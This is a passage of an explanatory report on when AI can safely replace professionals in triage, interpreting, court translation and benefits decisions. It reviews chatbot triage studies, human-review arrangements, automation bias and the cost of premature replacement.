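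The 51.6% comes from 33 misses in 64 answers about only two conditions, a worsening asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). Asthma accounted for 28 of the misses. In one version of the asthma case, the patient had low oxygen and rising carbon dioxide, which can precede respiratory failure. The chatbot identified the carbon dioxide as a warning sign but still advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, partly because the patient could speak in full sentences.

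After a peer reviewer questioned the small number of emergencies, the researchers also tested stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a tear in the aorta, and the chatbot sent all 128 cases to the emergency room. Across all six conditions, it missed 17% of emergencies. Neither 17% nor 52% is an estimate of the share it would miss in real use, because the researchers didn't choose the conditions to match how often each one occurs.

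The 128 correct answers are also weaker evidence than 128 independent tests would be. They came from eight vignettes with 16 variants each, and according to another comment in the published peer reviews, the variations had little effect on the chatbot's answers. If each vignette counts as one independent test, eight successes are compatible with a true miss rate of up to 31%.

Where the physicians had accepted two triage levels, the share of answers that shifted rose from 3.3% to 13.3% with remarks that could bias the answer. The remarks made no significant difference in urgent cases with one correct level. About half of all the shifts were toward less urgent care, and only about 3 of the 480 answers fell below what the physicians considered acceptable.

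Suicide warnings were less predictable. ChatGPT Health is supposed to show a crisis-line message to people at high risk. For a patient who had thought of a specific method of suicide, the message appeared in all 16 runs without test results and in none of the 16 runs with them. Blood test results don't reduce a patient's risk of suicide, so this is a clear fault, although it comes from a single scenario.

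The chatbot's stated confidence averaged 79% for correct answers and 76% for wrong ones, and for any given vignette it didn't predict which answers were right. A hospital therefore couldn't use these ratings to decide which patients a nurse should see.

The study didn't give the vignettes to triage nurses. They might have sent every asthma patient to the emergency room, or they too might have been reassured by a patient who could talk normally.

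### Do the results hold for other models and more natural questions?

OpenAI told Digital Health that the study didn't reflect how people typically use the product. It also said that it continuously updates the model, according to Pulse's *ChatGPT failed to spot over 50% of medical emergencies, study finds*.

The first objection has some merit. The researchers told the chatbot to use only the information in the message, and to pick a triage level even if it would normally ask a question. They replied to reviewers that real, incomplete messages were unlikely to produce better results than their tidy vignettes. That may be wrong if asking questions helps the chatbot more than tidy information does.

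Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, ran the original study's basic vignettes on six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. They varied the wording of the message and the form of the answer. On the four asthma and ketoacidosis vignettes, the results were:

| Wording of the message | Answer given as | Emergencies rated too low |
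|---|---|---|
| Original | One of four letters | 17% |
| Original | Free text | 35% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | One of four letters | 21% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Free text | 50% |

Many of the answers counted as misses in the last row were probably safe, even though the result looks like the original finding. For ketoacidosis without test results, the models typically told patients to check their glucose and ketones now, get seen today, and go straight to the emergency room if the readings were high or they couldn't check. The scale has no level between "now" and "within 24–48 hours," so the AI graders marked this advice as a miss. By contrast, the NHS 111 clinicians' scale has four levels for care within six hours.

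Changing the format may have changed the advice as well as the score, and the study design can't separate the two effects. In an earlier version of the paper, Fraile Navarro and colleagues argued that natural conversation fixes the poor performance of AI triage. They withdrew that claim after a fuller test, in which patient-style messages with free-text answers scored slightly worse overall than the original format.

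Asthma without test results remained a problem in every format. Even with the original wording and a letter, the models chose the emergency room in only 4 of 12 runs. But the clinician who checked the answers thought a same-day visit was appropriate for this patient. One clinician's opinion doesn't outweigh three physicians and two sets of guidelines, but it suggests part of the measured error is disagreement about the right answer. A hospital should settle such disagreements before it tests a system, because otherwise the vendor can dispute every miss.

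All six models date from early 2026 or before, and their makers have since released stronger ones. The retest also used the models directly instead of ChatGPT Health, so it doesn't show whether OpenAI has improved the product.

### What happens when real people use the chatbot?

Both studies gave the AI a complete and accurate description of the patient. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues tested what happens without one. They had 1,298 UK adults act out medical scenarios, such as a student having a sudden, severe headache. Participants had to name possible conditions and choose among five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly internet search or their own knowledge.

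| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

People without a chatbot chose the right course of action about as often as those with one, and they were better at naming a relevant condition.

Information got lost in both directions between participants and chatbots. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the participant's first message left out important details. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations, and participants often left it out of their final answer. Participants had to pick from an average of 2.2 suggested conditions, about a third of which were correct. Two people described the symptoms of a brain hemorrhage in very similar words, and the chatbot told one to seek emergency care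 and the other to lie down in a dark room.

These models are old, and newer ones may ask better questions. Participants were also acting from a script, so they couldn't notice symptoms it left out, and someone in real pain might try harder. But the study exposed a weakness in the usual ways of testing AI. The models' scores on medical exam questions were largely uncorrelated with how well people did when using the models. AI-simulated patients got better results than real people did, and their results only weakly predicted those of real people.

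A reliability threshold therefore has to apply to the whole service, including the questions it asks and what the patient does next. Fraile Navarro and colleagues recommend conversations with scripted answers, so that the AI can ask questions before giving advice. That would be better than a single message, but frightened patients may not answer every question as clearly as the script.

### Is advising the public the same as replacing a triage nurse?

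OpenAI says ChatGPT Health "isn't intended for diagnosis or treatment" (Healthcare Brew, 2026). Ramaswamy and colleagues respond that people use such tools for triage regardless of the disclaimer. Both points are fair, but advising someone at home and replacing a nurse are different tasks that need different thresholds.

When AI advises the public, it should be compared with what people would have done without it, as in Bean and colleagues' study. A chatbot that misses some emergencies could still do good if it persuades more people to seek help than it wrongly reassures. In an emergency department, AI should be compared with a nurse, who can see that a patient is gray and sweating, take a pulse and check again an hour later. Patients there have already sought help, and they may have no way to overrule software that puts them at the back of the queue.

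A service meant to give advice can also end up replacing professionals. Pulse reports that the UK government plans to add an AI "GP in your pocket" to the NHS app by 2028, for non-urgent questions. But someone or something must first decide whether a question is urgent, which is a triage decision. If the app makes that decision alone, it needs a threshold for missed emergencies, even if it never claims to handle emergencies.

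None of these AI tests followed real patients, so they can't show whether anyone would have died or recovered more slowly. A hospital or helpline could start with shadow running, in which the AI rates live cases while nurses still make every decision. Researchers would then check hospital records to see which patients had needed urgent care. Comparing the AI with nurses on the same patients would avoid mismatched definitions. The researchers would also measure over-triage, because the AI could otherwise outscore the nurses just by sending everyone to the emergency room.

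Such a test needs many patients because emergencies are uncommon. If the test must show that a system misses fewer than 5% of emergencies, and a system that misses 2% should usually pass, testers need about 260 emergencies and can allow up to seven misses. If one call in 100 is an emergency, they need about 26,000 calls. A national helpline could run this test fairly easily, since NHS 111 triages more than 50,000 calls a day and Sexton and colleagues have shown that researchers can link calls to hospital records.

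Shadow running can't show how patients would describe their symptoms to a machine or whether they would follow its advice. Finding out would require the AI to talk to real callers while a nurse listened, ready to step in before anyone acted on a dangerous answer.

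## Does human review make an unreliable system safe?

Having a human reviewer doesn't by itself make a service safe, because reviewers often accept a machine's errors and sometimes add their own. A nurse who listens in on an AI triage call, for example, can stop dangerous advice only if she recognizes it in time. Rule-makers tend to assume that reviewers will recognize errors in time, and Spatola (2026) writes in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* that keeping a human in the loop is becoming the default safeguard in American rules on government AI. Review can work well, and the best example is a large Swedish trial of breast screening.

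### Which errors can a person catch?

People and AI systems can share a task in four main ways:

| Arrangement | Errors it can catch | Errors it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| A person approves every output | Errors that show up in the material the reviewer sees | Plausible errors, and errors that only missing evidence would reveal |
| A person handles only doubtful cases | Errors the system is unsure about | Confident errors |
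| A person audits a random sample | Common errors, often after they have done harm | Most individual errors, and rare types of error |
| A person is available on request | Errors the user notices | Errors the user can't see |

Suppose a captioned call shows "fifty" when the pharmacist said "fifteen." A captioner who checks every line can fix the error because she hears the audio. If the software sends her only the lines it is unsure about, she may never see this error. An auditor might find it a week later. A button for requesting a captioner won't help, because the reader has no reason to press it.

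Auditing stops few errors, but it is the only one of the four arrangements that measures how many there are. An agency that rechecks a random 2% of its decisions finds only about 2% of its errors, but it can estimate the error rate for all its decisions. When a person approves every output, the number of corrections shows only how many errors that person noticed. An audit is therefore worth adding to whichever other arrangement an agency uses.

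Lawyers and engineers often use a different set of labels. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a human as in the loop (approving each decision), on the loop (watching and stepping in for exceptions) or over the loop (setting goals and reviewing overall performance). These labels describe the person's position, so a patient can't tell from them how many errors will get through.

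### When should software pass a case to a person?

Reviewing only doubtful cases requires a rule for deferral, which means passing a case to a human when the system's confidence is too low. The simplest rule compares the cost of a review with the expected cost of skipping it. If the system is 97% confident, there should be a 3% chance that it is wrong. If an error costs $2,000, skipping the review costs $60 on average, so a $40 review is worthwhile. At 99% confidence, skipping it costs only $20 on average, so it isn't. In general, a case should go to a person when:

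confidence < 1 − (cost of review ÷ cost of an error)

With these figures, the threshold is 1 − 40/2,000, or 98%. It rises with the cost of a mistake, from 60% for a $100 mistake to 99.8% for a false fraud accusation that would cost someone $20,000.

The rule assumes that the reviewer always corrects the error. If reviewers catch only half the errors, a review is worth half as much and the threshold falls to 96%. The rule then sends fewer cases to reviewers, and more errors reach the public. The rule also minimizes average cost without limiting serious errors, so an agency still needs a separate cap on those.

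A bigger problem is that the system's confidence may be wrong. A well-calibrated system is right in 98% of the cases it rates at 98%. Suppose a system reports 99% confidence on cases it gets right only 90% of the time. The rule skips the review to save $40, even though skipping it costs $200 on average.

If an overconfident system still gives its riskier cases lower confidence scores, an agency can fix the problem by checking past cases and adjusting the cutoff for human review. But no cutoff will work if the scores don't separate right answers from wrong ones. ChatGPT Health came close to this in the triage study by Ramaswamy and colleagues, where it was almost as confident when wrong as when right.

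Confidence is harder to measure in interpreting apps because they work in steps. If speech recognition turns "leads" into "leaks," the translation software can correctly assign high confidence to its translation of "leaks." An app that calls an interpreter when confidence is low, as LingualAI's developers propose, therefore needs a confidence score that covers all the steps together.

Some systems have no way to hand a decision over to a person. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) includes automatic handover in its list of false assumptions about oversight. Even a system that detects high uncertainty may carry on unless its designers gave it a way to stop. The supervisor suggests that benefits software should alert a person when, for example, income records conflict with what the applicant declared. MiDAS did roughly the opposite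 when it treated a discrepancy and an unanswered questionnaire as fraud.

### Do people and AI do better together?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), the best-known study of combining people with AI, pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two alone. The shortfall was 0.23 standard deviations, which is usually considered small.

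The average hides a large difference. When people were better than the AI, the combination outperformed both, by 0.46 standard deviations over the people. When the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI alone by 0.54. In one pair of tests with the same design, participants had to spot fake hotel reviews or identify birds:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
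| Fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Bird images | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to overrule the AI, while people who are bad at it overrule answers they should have accepted. If so, review works best on a system that is worse than its reviewers, and the benefit may shrink or reverse as the system improves.

These experiments don't show that agencies should simply pick the better of the two. An agency that hasn't tested both doesn't know which is better. Also, most of the experiments measured average performance, and a reviewer can lower average accuracy while catching the worst errors. For example, a reviewer who wrongly changes ten appointment times but corrects one tenfold overdose has probably done more good than harm.

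Newer AI hasn't changed the pattern. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated their earlier analysis for generative AI, using AI agents for nearly all the searching, reading and data extraction. Across 420 papers, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the much smaller set of comparisons that also tested AI alone, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of people alone and AI alone. The researchers themselves checked only 30 papers at each stage, so some of the data may be wrong, but the result closely matches their earlier one, which drew on almost entirely different studies.

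The 2026 analysis also found better results when people and AI did different parts of a task. In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, and only three experiments divided the work in advance. The 2026 finding is only a correlation, but it suggests that having the AI draft and a person approve became standard without much evidence that it is the best arrangement.

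*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a randomized trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases with or without GPT-4. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial used only six cases and a model that is now old, and it didn't establish why the physicians gained so little. They may have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impressions.

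### Why did AI work so well in breast screening?

In Swedish breast screening, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. Between April 2021 and December 2022, a trial called MASAI randomly assigned 105,934 women to this double reading or to AI-supported reading. The AI system, Transpara 1.7.0, sent each scan to one or two radiologists and highlighted suspicious areas. About 90% of the scans went to a single radiologist, according to the review *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*.

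*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the workload and the cancers found. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added interval cancers, which are cancers that screening missed and doctors diagnosed between screening rounds or within two years of the last round.

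| Result | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening caught | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

AI cut the number of readings by 44%. The non-inferiority margin for interval cancers was a rate 20% higher than with two radiologists. The estimated rate with AI was 12% lower, with a confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher, so AI-supported screening narrowly passed. It probably missed fewer cancers than double reading.

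This is consistent with the pooled experiments, because MASAI compared a combination of people and AI with people alone, and combinations usually do better than people alone. The trial didn't test AI alone, so it can't show whether the remaining radiologist helped. At least one radiologist still read every scan, so the trial doesn't support full replacement.

Much of MASAI's value comes from its design. It tested the radiologists and the software together, in the real screening program, against the service women would otherwise have received. The researchers then waited to see which cancers had been missed instead of relying on graders' opinions. The main gap concerns overdiagnosis, since finding more cancers isn't better if they would never have caused harm. As Sánchez notes, the trial didn't measure this or deaths from breast cancer.

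Screening is also unusually well suited to combining AI with human review. A radiologist can check a highlighted spot in seconds and return to the image later. A reviewer can't go back to an interpreter's spoken sentence once someone has acted on it, and checking whether a benefits claimant left a job for a good reason can take as long as deciding the case from scratch. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* cautions that even in breast screening, the gains depend on which AI tool a clinic uses and how.

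### How strong is automation bias?

The clearest measurement of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when it is wrong, also comes from mammography. Sánchez describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

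| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of the ratings wrong when the suggestion was wrong. The researchers invented the suggestions and made them wrong far more often than a real product's would be, and none of them would affect a patient. The size of the effect could therefore be quite different in a clinic.

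Reviewers can also make mistakes when the system flags nothing. In a study of ten British screening readers, an AI system failed to flag certain cancers. The median reader caught 71% of them without the AI and 39% with it. This should worry states that use software to choose which SNAP cases get a second look. If caseworkers start to assume that unflagged cases are correct, they may miss errors they would once have found.

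Training alone doesn't seem to solve the problem. In another trial that Sánchez reviews, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI still reasoned less accurately when a language model gave them wrong advice. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have helped somewhat. The bias also isn't specific to AI advice, since one experiment found that wrong advice misled physicians about as much when they thought it came from a human expert.

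The effort needed to correct an error also matters. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions in a labeling task. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra work. Many offices create this obstacle by letting staff approve a decision with one click but requiring a written explanation to change it.

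### What stops reviewers from doing the job?

Automation bias can affect even a careful reviewer with plenty of time, which most reviewers in public agencies don't have. If an agency makes 1 million decisions a year and spends ten minutes reviewing each one, it needs about 100 full-time reviewers. At one minute each, it needs about ten. An agency that bought the software to save money will be tempted to choose the shorter review, but nobody can check a household's rent, wages and immigration status in a minute. Even an unbiased reviewer can't notice an error in a document she has no time to open. Studies disagree on whether time pressure also worsens automation bias, and *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists, suggests that this may depend on the task.

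Reviewing becomes duller as the software improves, because there are fewer errors to find. If the software makes a serious error in one case out of 200 and a reviewer checks 60 cases a day, she will see one about every three days. Over time, she may also lose the skill she needs to recognize such errors.

Other reviewers lack the necessary information. A doctor who speaks no Spanish can't check a Spanish translation. A caseworker who sees only the software's summary of a payslip can't tell if the software misread it. *Rethinking the Loop* (Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban, 2025), a report on AI in public benefits, recommends giving staff the original documents as well as the software's reading of them. It also warns against targets that reward speed, since a reviewer who stops to investigate will fall behind colleagues who don't.

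Finally, reviewers may have no real power to overrule the system. Employees who overrule the software have to explain themselves if they turn out to be wrong, but they can blame the software if they follow it. Some agencies also let staff adjust a result only within limits. In 2020, England's exam regulator used an algorithm that gave about 40% of students lower grades than their teachers had predicted. According to EDPS, the regulator's outside advisory group had no power to change how the algorithm worked.

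One promising remedy is to have reviewers record their own judgment before they see the AI's. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban cite an experiment in which this reduced the influence of wrong advice. But the reviewer then has to do the whole task, so the agency saves little labor. This approach suits decisions with very high stakes, such as fraud findings, better than routine ones.

### Should the law require a human reviewer?

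Green (2021) examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms and found that people mostly can't do the oversight expected of them. As a result, the policies create a false sense of security and make faulty algorithms look acceptable. They also let agencies and vendors blame the employee who approved the decision when something goes wrong.

Before an agency uses an algorithm, Green would require it to justify using one at all and to produce evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public would then review the case, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval.

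The evidence on automation bias largely supports the first flaw, though "can't" is too strong as a general rule. Radiologists in MASAI oversaw an algorithm successfully, and people improved on weaker AI in many of the pooled experiments. The second flaw is harder to dismiss. When the Michigan agency reviewed fraud findings in which an investigator had taken part, it had to reverse 44% of them, so a person's involvement did not make those findings safe.

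Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban accept much of this criticism but still want people involved in individual decisions. They admit that research doesn't yet show which kind of review works in benefits offices. They therefore advise agencies to monitor whatever method they choose and to consult applicants, who often spot errors that staff can't. They also suggest that agencies consider presuming applicants qualify when cases can't be reviewed in time. This would give agencies a strong reason to hire enough reviewers, but it could increase overpayments, which now cost states money under the SNAP rules.

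Martin, Surani and colleagues (2024) warn in *The Spectrum of AI Integration*, a Stanford chapter on benefits decisions, that a single package of safeguards for all AI would treat software that checks forms for blank answers like software that denies claims. If many people opted out of the form checker, the agency would have to run two systems and everyone would wait longer. The existing service is also often bad. In 2022, nearly half of SNAP denials were incorrect or came without proper notice.

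One proposal is to match the amount of scrutiny to the system's autonomy and to have staff regularly check a random sample of its output, which is called a "human alongside the loop." This is sensible, but a system can have more autonomy in practice than it has officially. A tool that only recommends denials is in effect making the decisions if staff follow its recommendations whether they are right or wrong. EDPS suggests that where staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the agency should treat it as if it were operating on its own. An agency can check for this by testing how often staff reject bad recommendations.

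### How has review worked in Orange County's court?

Orange County's Superior Court in California is one of the few courts that have published what their reviewers found. Its translation software, the Court Application for Translation (CAT), originally used a version of Microsoft's translator trained on legal glossaries and court forms. According to the National Center for State Courts' *Navigating AI in court translation*, the court hired certified translators and interpreters for quality control, tracked errors and put disclaimers on translated documents.

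The court began with educational material and video scripts. Between October 2024 and April 2025, certified professionals reviewed 113 translated sections, as reported in Cyberjustice Laboratory's *AI-Assisted Translation in the Courts*:

| Language | No changes needed | Minor corrections | Major errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 80% | 17% | 3% |
| Vietnamese | 57% | 39% | 4% |

This is a good use of AI for leaflets and scripts. The reviewers know both languages, can see the original and aren't working while a defendant waits. They also correct each text once, and thousands of people may then read it.

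The court's automatic measure would have been a poor substitute for human reviewers. BLEU, which scores how closely a machine's wording matches a human translation, gave Spanish 66 out of 100 and Vietnamese 64, yet more than twice as many Vietnamese sections as Spanish ones needed correcting.

These figures are for the software's output before review, and the court hasn't published how many errors remained afterwards. It could estimate this by having two translators check the same sections separately. Suppose the first finds 20 major errors, the second finds 15, and 12 are on both lists. The second translator found 12 of the first one's 20, or 60%, so the 15 she found are probably about 60% of the total, which would be 25. Together they found 23, leaving about two. The number they missed is probably higher, because both translators are likely to miss the subtlest errors.

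The next stage was riskier because it involved juvenile dependency cases, which decide whether a child needs protection and may be taken from its parents. The reports in these cases often run to more than 75 pages, and interpreters used to spend hours translating each one aloud. *Court Application for Translation (CAT)* (Sanchez and Howard, 2025), a presentation by two of the court's senior managers, describes a careful plan to pilot CAT in mid-September 2025 in one courtroom with one type of report. But on August 21, after what the managers call an "interpreter crisis," the court began using CAT for all reports in all dependency courtrooms.

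Their presentation includes no accuracy figures for these reports, and they don't mention whether a translator checks each one before a parent reads it. The earlier results are not very reassuring. If a long report had 30 sections, each with a 3% chance of a major error, the report would have about a 60% chance of containing at least one. Dependency reports are probably harder to translate than leaflets, although the court has since adopted a large language model that may be better than the original software.

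The comparison behind that change also had a weakness. A certified translator, who didn't know which system had produced each text, gave the language model an average of 3.75 out of 5 and the Microsoft system 2.80. But the scale ran from "incoherent" to "fluent and natural," so a fluent sentence that reversed a social worker's recommendation could have scored 5.

### Testing the reviewer and the software together

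A reliability threshold should apply to what reaches the patient or applicant after any review. Testing the software alone and assuming that reviewers will catch the rest isn't enough, because reviewers can miss errors and introduce new ones. Suppose software gets 20 outputs in 1,000 wrong. Reviewers correct ten of them but also wrongly change 1% of the 980 correct outputs, which adds about ten new errors. The agency can truthfully report that its staff catch half of the software's errors, even though the public gets about as many errors as it would without review. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) therefore recommends measuring both how often people catch AI errors and how often they leave correct output alone.

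A good test would compare three versions of the service on similar cases: professionals working as they do now, the AI alone, and reviewers using the AI. Graders who don't know which version produced each result would count the serious errors. The test should record the AI-only results without putting them into effect. If the AI alone makes fewer serious errors than reviewers using the AI, the review process is doing harm and the agency needs to redesign it.

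Reviewers should have their normal caseload, deadlines and screens during the test. An agency that gives its best staff an hour per case will learn very little about how they perform when they have five minutes.

An agency can plant known errors to measure how many its reviewers catch. If they catch all of 29 planted errors, the agency can be 95% confident that they catch at least 90% of errors like those. The planted errors should be rare, because reviewers who find one every few minutes will stay more alert than usual. If real errors occur in one case out of 200, planting 29 at that rate takes 5,800 cases. Mistakes the system has made are better to plant than invented ones, and the agency must remove all planted errors before any decision takes effect.

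Arrangements with less review need further checks. If people review only low-confidence cases, graders should also examine a random sample of the high-confidence ones. If a person is available on request, the test should count the users who received a serious error and didn't ask for help.

Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban advise managers to investigate any sudden drop in how often staff overrule the system after launch. The software may have improved, or the reviewers may have stopped reading the cases. Continuing to plant a few errors would help managers tell which. Managers should also repeat the test if working conditions change, since reviewers who passed with 40 cases a day may not pass with 80.

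## When does replacing professionals too early cost more than it saves?

Replacing professionals too early costs more than it saves when the harm from extra serious errors exceeds the agency's savings on staff. An agency can overlook this because other people usually bear most of the harm.

### Where is the break-even point?

Replacement is worthwhile only if:

saving per case > extra serious errors per case × cost of each error

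Suppose a human interpreter costs £60 per case and an AI costs £5, so replacement saves £55 per case. If a serious error costs £5,000 on average, replacement breaks even at 55 ÷ 5,000, or 1.1 extra serious errors per 100 cases. If interpreters make serious errors in 0.5% of cases, replacement loses money once the AI makes them in more than 1.6%.

The £5,000 covers everyone's losses, including extra treatment, missed wages and the weeks someone spends getting a wrong decision reversed. The agency pays only part of this. Suppose it bears £500 of each error, and the AI makes serious errors in an extra 1.5% of cases:

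| Per case | Agency | Everyone else | Society as a whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saving on staff | +£55.00 | £0 | +£55.00 |
| Cost of extra errors | −£7.50 | −£67.50 | −£75.00 |
| Result | +£47.50 | −£67.50 | −£20.00 |

With 100,000 cases a year, the agency could report a saving of £4.75 million while the people it serves lose £6.75 million. The agency would keep saving money until extra errors reached 11%, ten times the break-even point for society. This can happen without any dishonesty, because a manager who compares the software's price with the payroll will find that replacement saves money, and the agency's accounts will show the same.

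Delay widens the gap. Robodebt and MiDAS eventually cost their governments a great deal in refunds and settlements, but the governments paid much of this money years after the decisions that led to the payments.

People will disagree about the £5,000, so it helps to use the formula to find the break-even cost of an error instead. At 1.5% extra errors, replacement loses money if the average error costs more than about £3,700. A hospital may find it easier to decide whether its average error costs more than that than to agree on an exact cost.

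A short pilot can badly underestimate the average cost of a serious error. Suppose 99 out of 100 serious errors cost £1,000 each and the other costs £401,000 because it leaves someone permanently disabled. The average is £5,000. A pilot of 1,000 cases would produce about 15 extra errors, with an 86% chance that none of them disables anyone. In that case, the agency would estimate the cost at £1,000 per error and set the break-even point at 5.5%, which is five times too high.

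### Is this "so-so automation"?

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo call automation "so-so" when it displaces workers without raising productivity much. In their account, workers lose the tasks that machines take over, but lower costs can also make the economy grow, which creates demand for workers in other tasks. A machine that is barely better than a worker takes away as many tasks as a much better machine would, but creates very little of that new demand. Their standard examples are self-checkout and automated phone menus, which Acemoglu says in Robohub's *Study finds stronger links between automation and inequality* reduce firms' costs only "a little bit."

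Brown's *The lure of 'so-so technology,' and how to avoid it* reports Acemoglu's explanations for why companies buy such machines. Some believe the hype, and some accept poor results now because they hope to gather data and be ahead in ten years. Companies also ignore what displaced workers lose, which the break-even formula above leaves out too. The explanation that fits essential services best is that the machine shifts work to customers, who scan their own groceries or work through a phone menu. Acemoglu notes that American airlines, which face little competition, keep investing in automated phone service even though customers dislike it. A benefits office has no competitors for dissatisfied claimants to turn to.

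The formula should include these shifted costs. If an app adds 20 minutes to each case and the user's time is worth £15 an hour, the saving falls from £55 to £50 and the break-even point from 1.1% to 1.0%. That change is small, but if the agency were saving only £6 on a phone call, £5 of lost time would cancel most of the saving.

The cost can also fall on another public body. Suppose a helpline saves £10 a call by replacing nurses with software, but the software sends an extra 5% of callers to an emergency department at £200 a visit. Those visits cost the hospital an average of £10 per call, which cancels the helpline's saving even if the software misses no more emergencies than the nurses did.

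In other ways, "so-so" describes these services poorly, because the savings can be large. Automatic captions cost companies about 40% less than captions with a human captioner and arrived sooner. That is a gain in productivity unless serious errors increased, which nobody has measured.

Singh and colleagues estimate that interpreting a ten-minute conversation costs a few cents with LingualAI and $6.90 to $10.60 with a remote interpreter, so the app saves more than 99%. But if a serious error costs $5,000, one extra error in about 730 conversations cancels the saving at the lower interpreter price, and one in about 470 cancels it at the higher price. A hospital could therefore cut its interpreting bill to almost nothing and still leave its patients worse off by more than it saved.

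Automation is also less likely to create new demand for workers in a public service. When a company's costs fall, it can cut its price and sell more, and may need more staff for the work that machines can't do. A court doesn't sell interpreting, so lower costs lead to more of it only if the court spends the savings on it, for example by hiring interpreters for complex hearings or for languages it now covers badly. If the state uses the money to close a budget gap, interpreters lose work and the service doesn't improve.

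### How much is it worth to wait?

The break-even formula assumes that an agency can reverse replacement at any time. If it can't, waiting for better information may be worth more than starting now, even when the formula favors replacement on average.

Suppose a court has 10,000 cases a year and is planning for ten years, with the same £55 saving per case and £5,000 cost per error. Its AI is equally likely to be good, with 0.3% extra serious errors, or bad, with 1.7%. Society would gain £40 a case from the good version and lose £30 a case from the bad one. The average gain is £5 a case, so replacing interpreters today is worthwhile according to the formula. But the court could instead spend a year running the AI in the background to find out which kind it has.

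| Decision | If the AI is good | If the AI is bad | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace now, with no way back | +£4.0 million | −£3.0 million | +£0.5 million |
| Replace now, and take four years to bring interpreters back | +£4.0 million | −£1.2 million | +£1.4 million |
| Test for a year, then decide | +£3.6 million | £0 | +£1.8 million |
| Replace now, and bring interpreters back after one year | +£4.0 million | −£0.3 million | +£1.85 million |

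Waiting gives up a year of savings if the AI is good but avoids all the losses if it is bad. On average, waiting is worth £1.3 million more than a replacement the court can't undo. Economists call this option value, the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. This advantage disappears in the last row, where replacing now does slightly better than waiting. That row assumes the court keeps checking for errors after it switches, because otherwise it would never learn that the AI was bad.

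The table leaves out the cost of the test, which is modest for a court this size. If grading a conversation costs £30, a test of 3,000 conversations costs £90,000. But for a language with 100 cases a year, waiting is worth only £13,000, so the court would lose money by running the test alone. Courts that need the same rare language would have to share the cost or keep their interpreters.

How quickly a court can bring interpreters back depends on whether any are left. AI is likely to take the routine cases first, and these provide much of an interpreter's income and give trainees somewhere to learn. Suppose a region has five Punjabi interpreters and an app takes 80% of their work. The remaining work supports one full-time interpreter, who can't cover two hearings at once or work every night. The other four will find different jobs. When the app goes down or can't follow a witness's dialect,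 the court will have only one interpreter available to do the work of several.

An agency can prevent this by paying to keep a reserve of professionals. If the court in the example kept interpreters on a fifth of its cases, it would give up £110,000 of its £550,000 annual saving. Those cases should include some ordinary ones, so that new interpreters have cases to start on. Whether the reserve is worth £110,000 depends on how quickly the profession would otherwise shrink.

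### Has translation software already shrunk the profession?

Translators have dealt with free machine translation for longer than most professionals have dealt with AI. *Lost in translation* (Frey and Llanos-Paredes, 2025) studies translator jobs in the United States after Google Translate became a phone app in 2010. The underlying paper compares 695 local labor markets and finds that translator employment did worse where people used Google Translate more. According to Mindplex's *AI Translation Revolution Crushes Language Jobs* (2025), the researchers linked a slight increase in use to 0.71% lower growth in translator jobs, and estimated about 28,000 fewer positions as a result.

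Places that adopted the app quickly may differ in other ways that affect translators, such as having more immigrants or more technology companies. The researchers therefore also used an instrumental variable, a statistical technique that relies only on differences in app use that should have no other connection with translators' jobs. The result held up, but how convincing it is depends on that assumption, which nobody can fully test.

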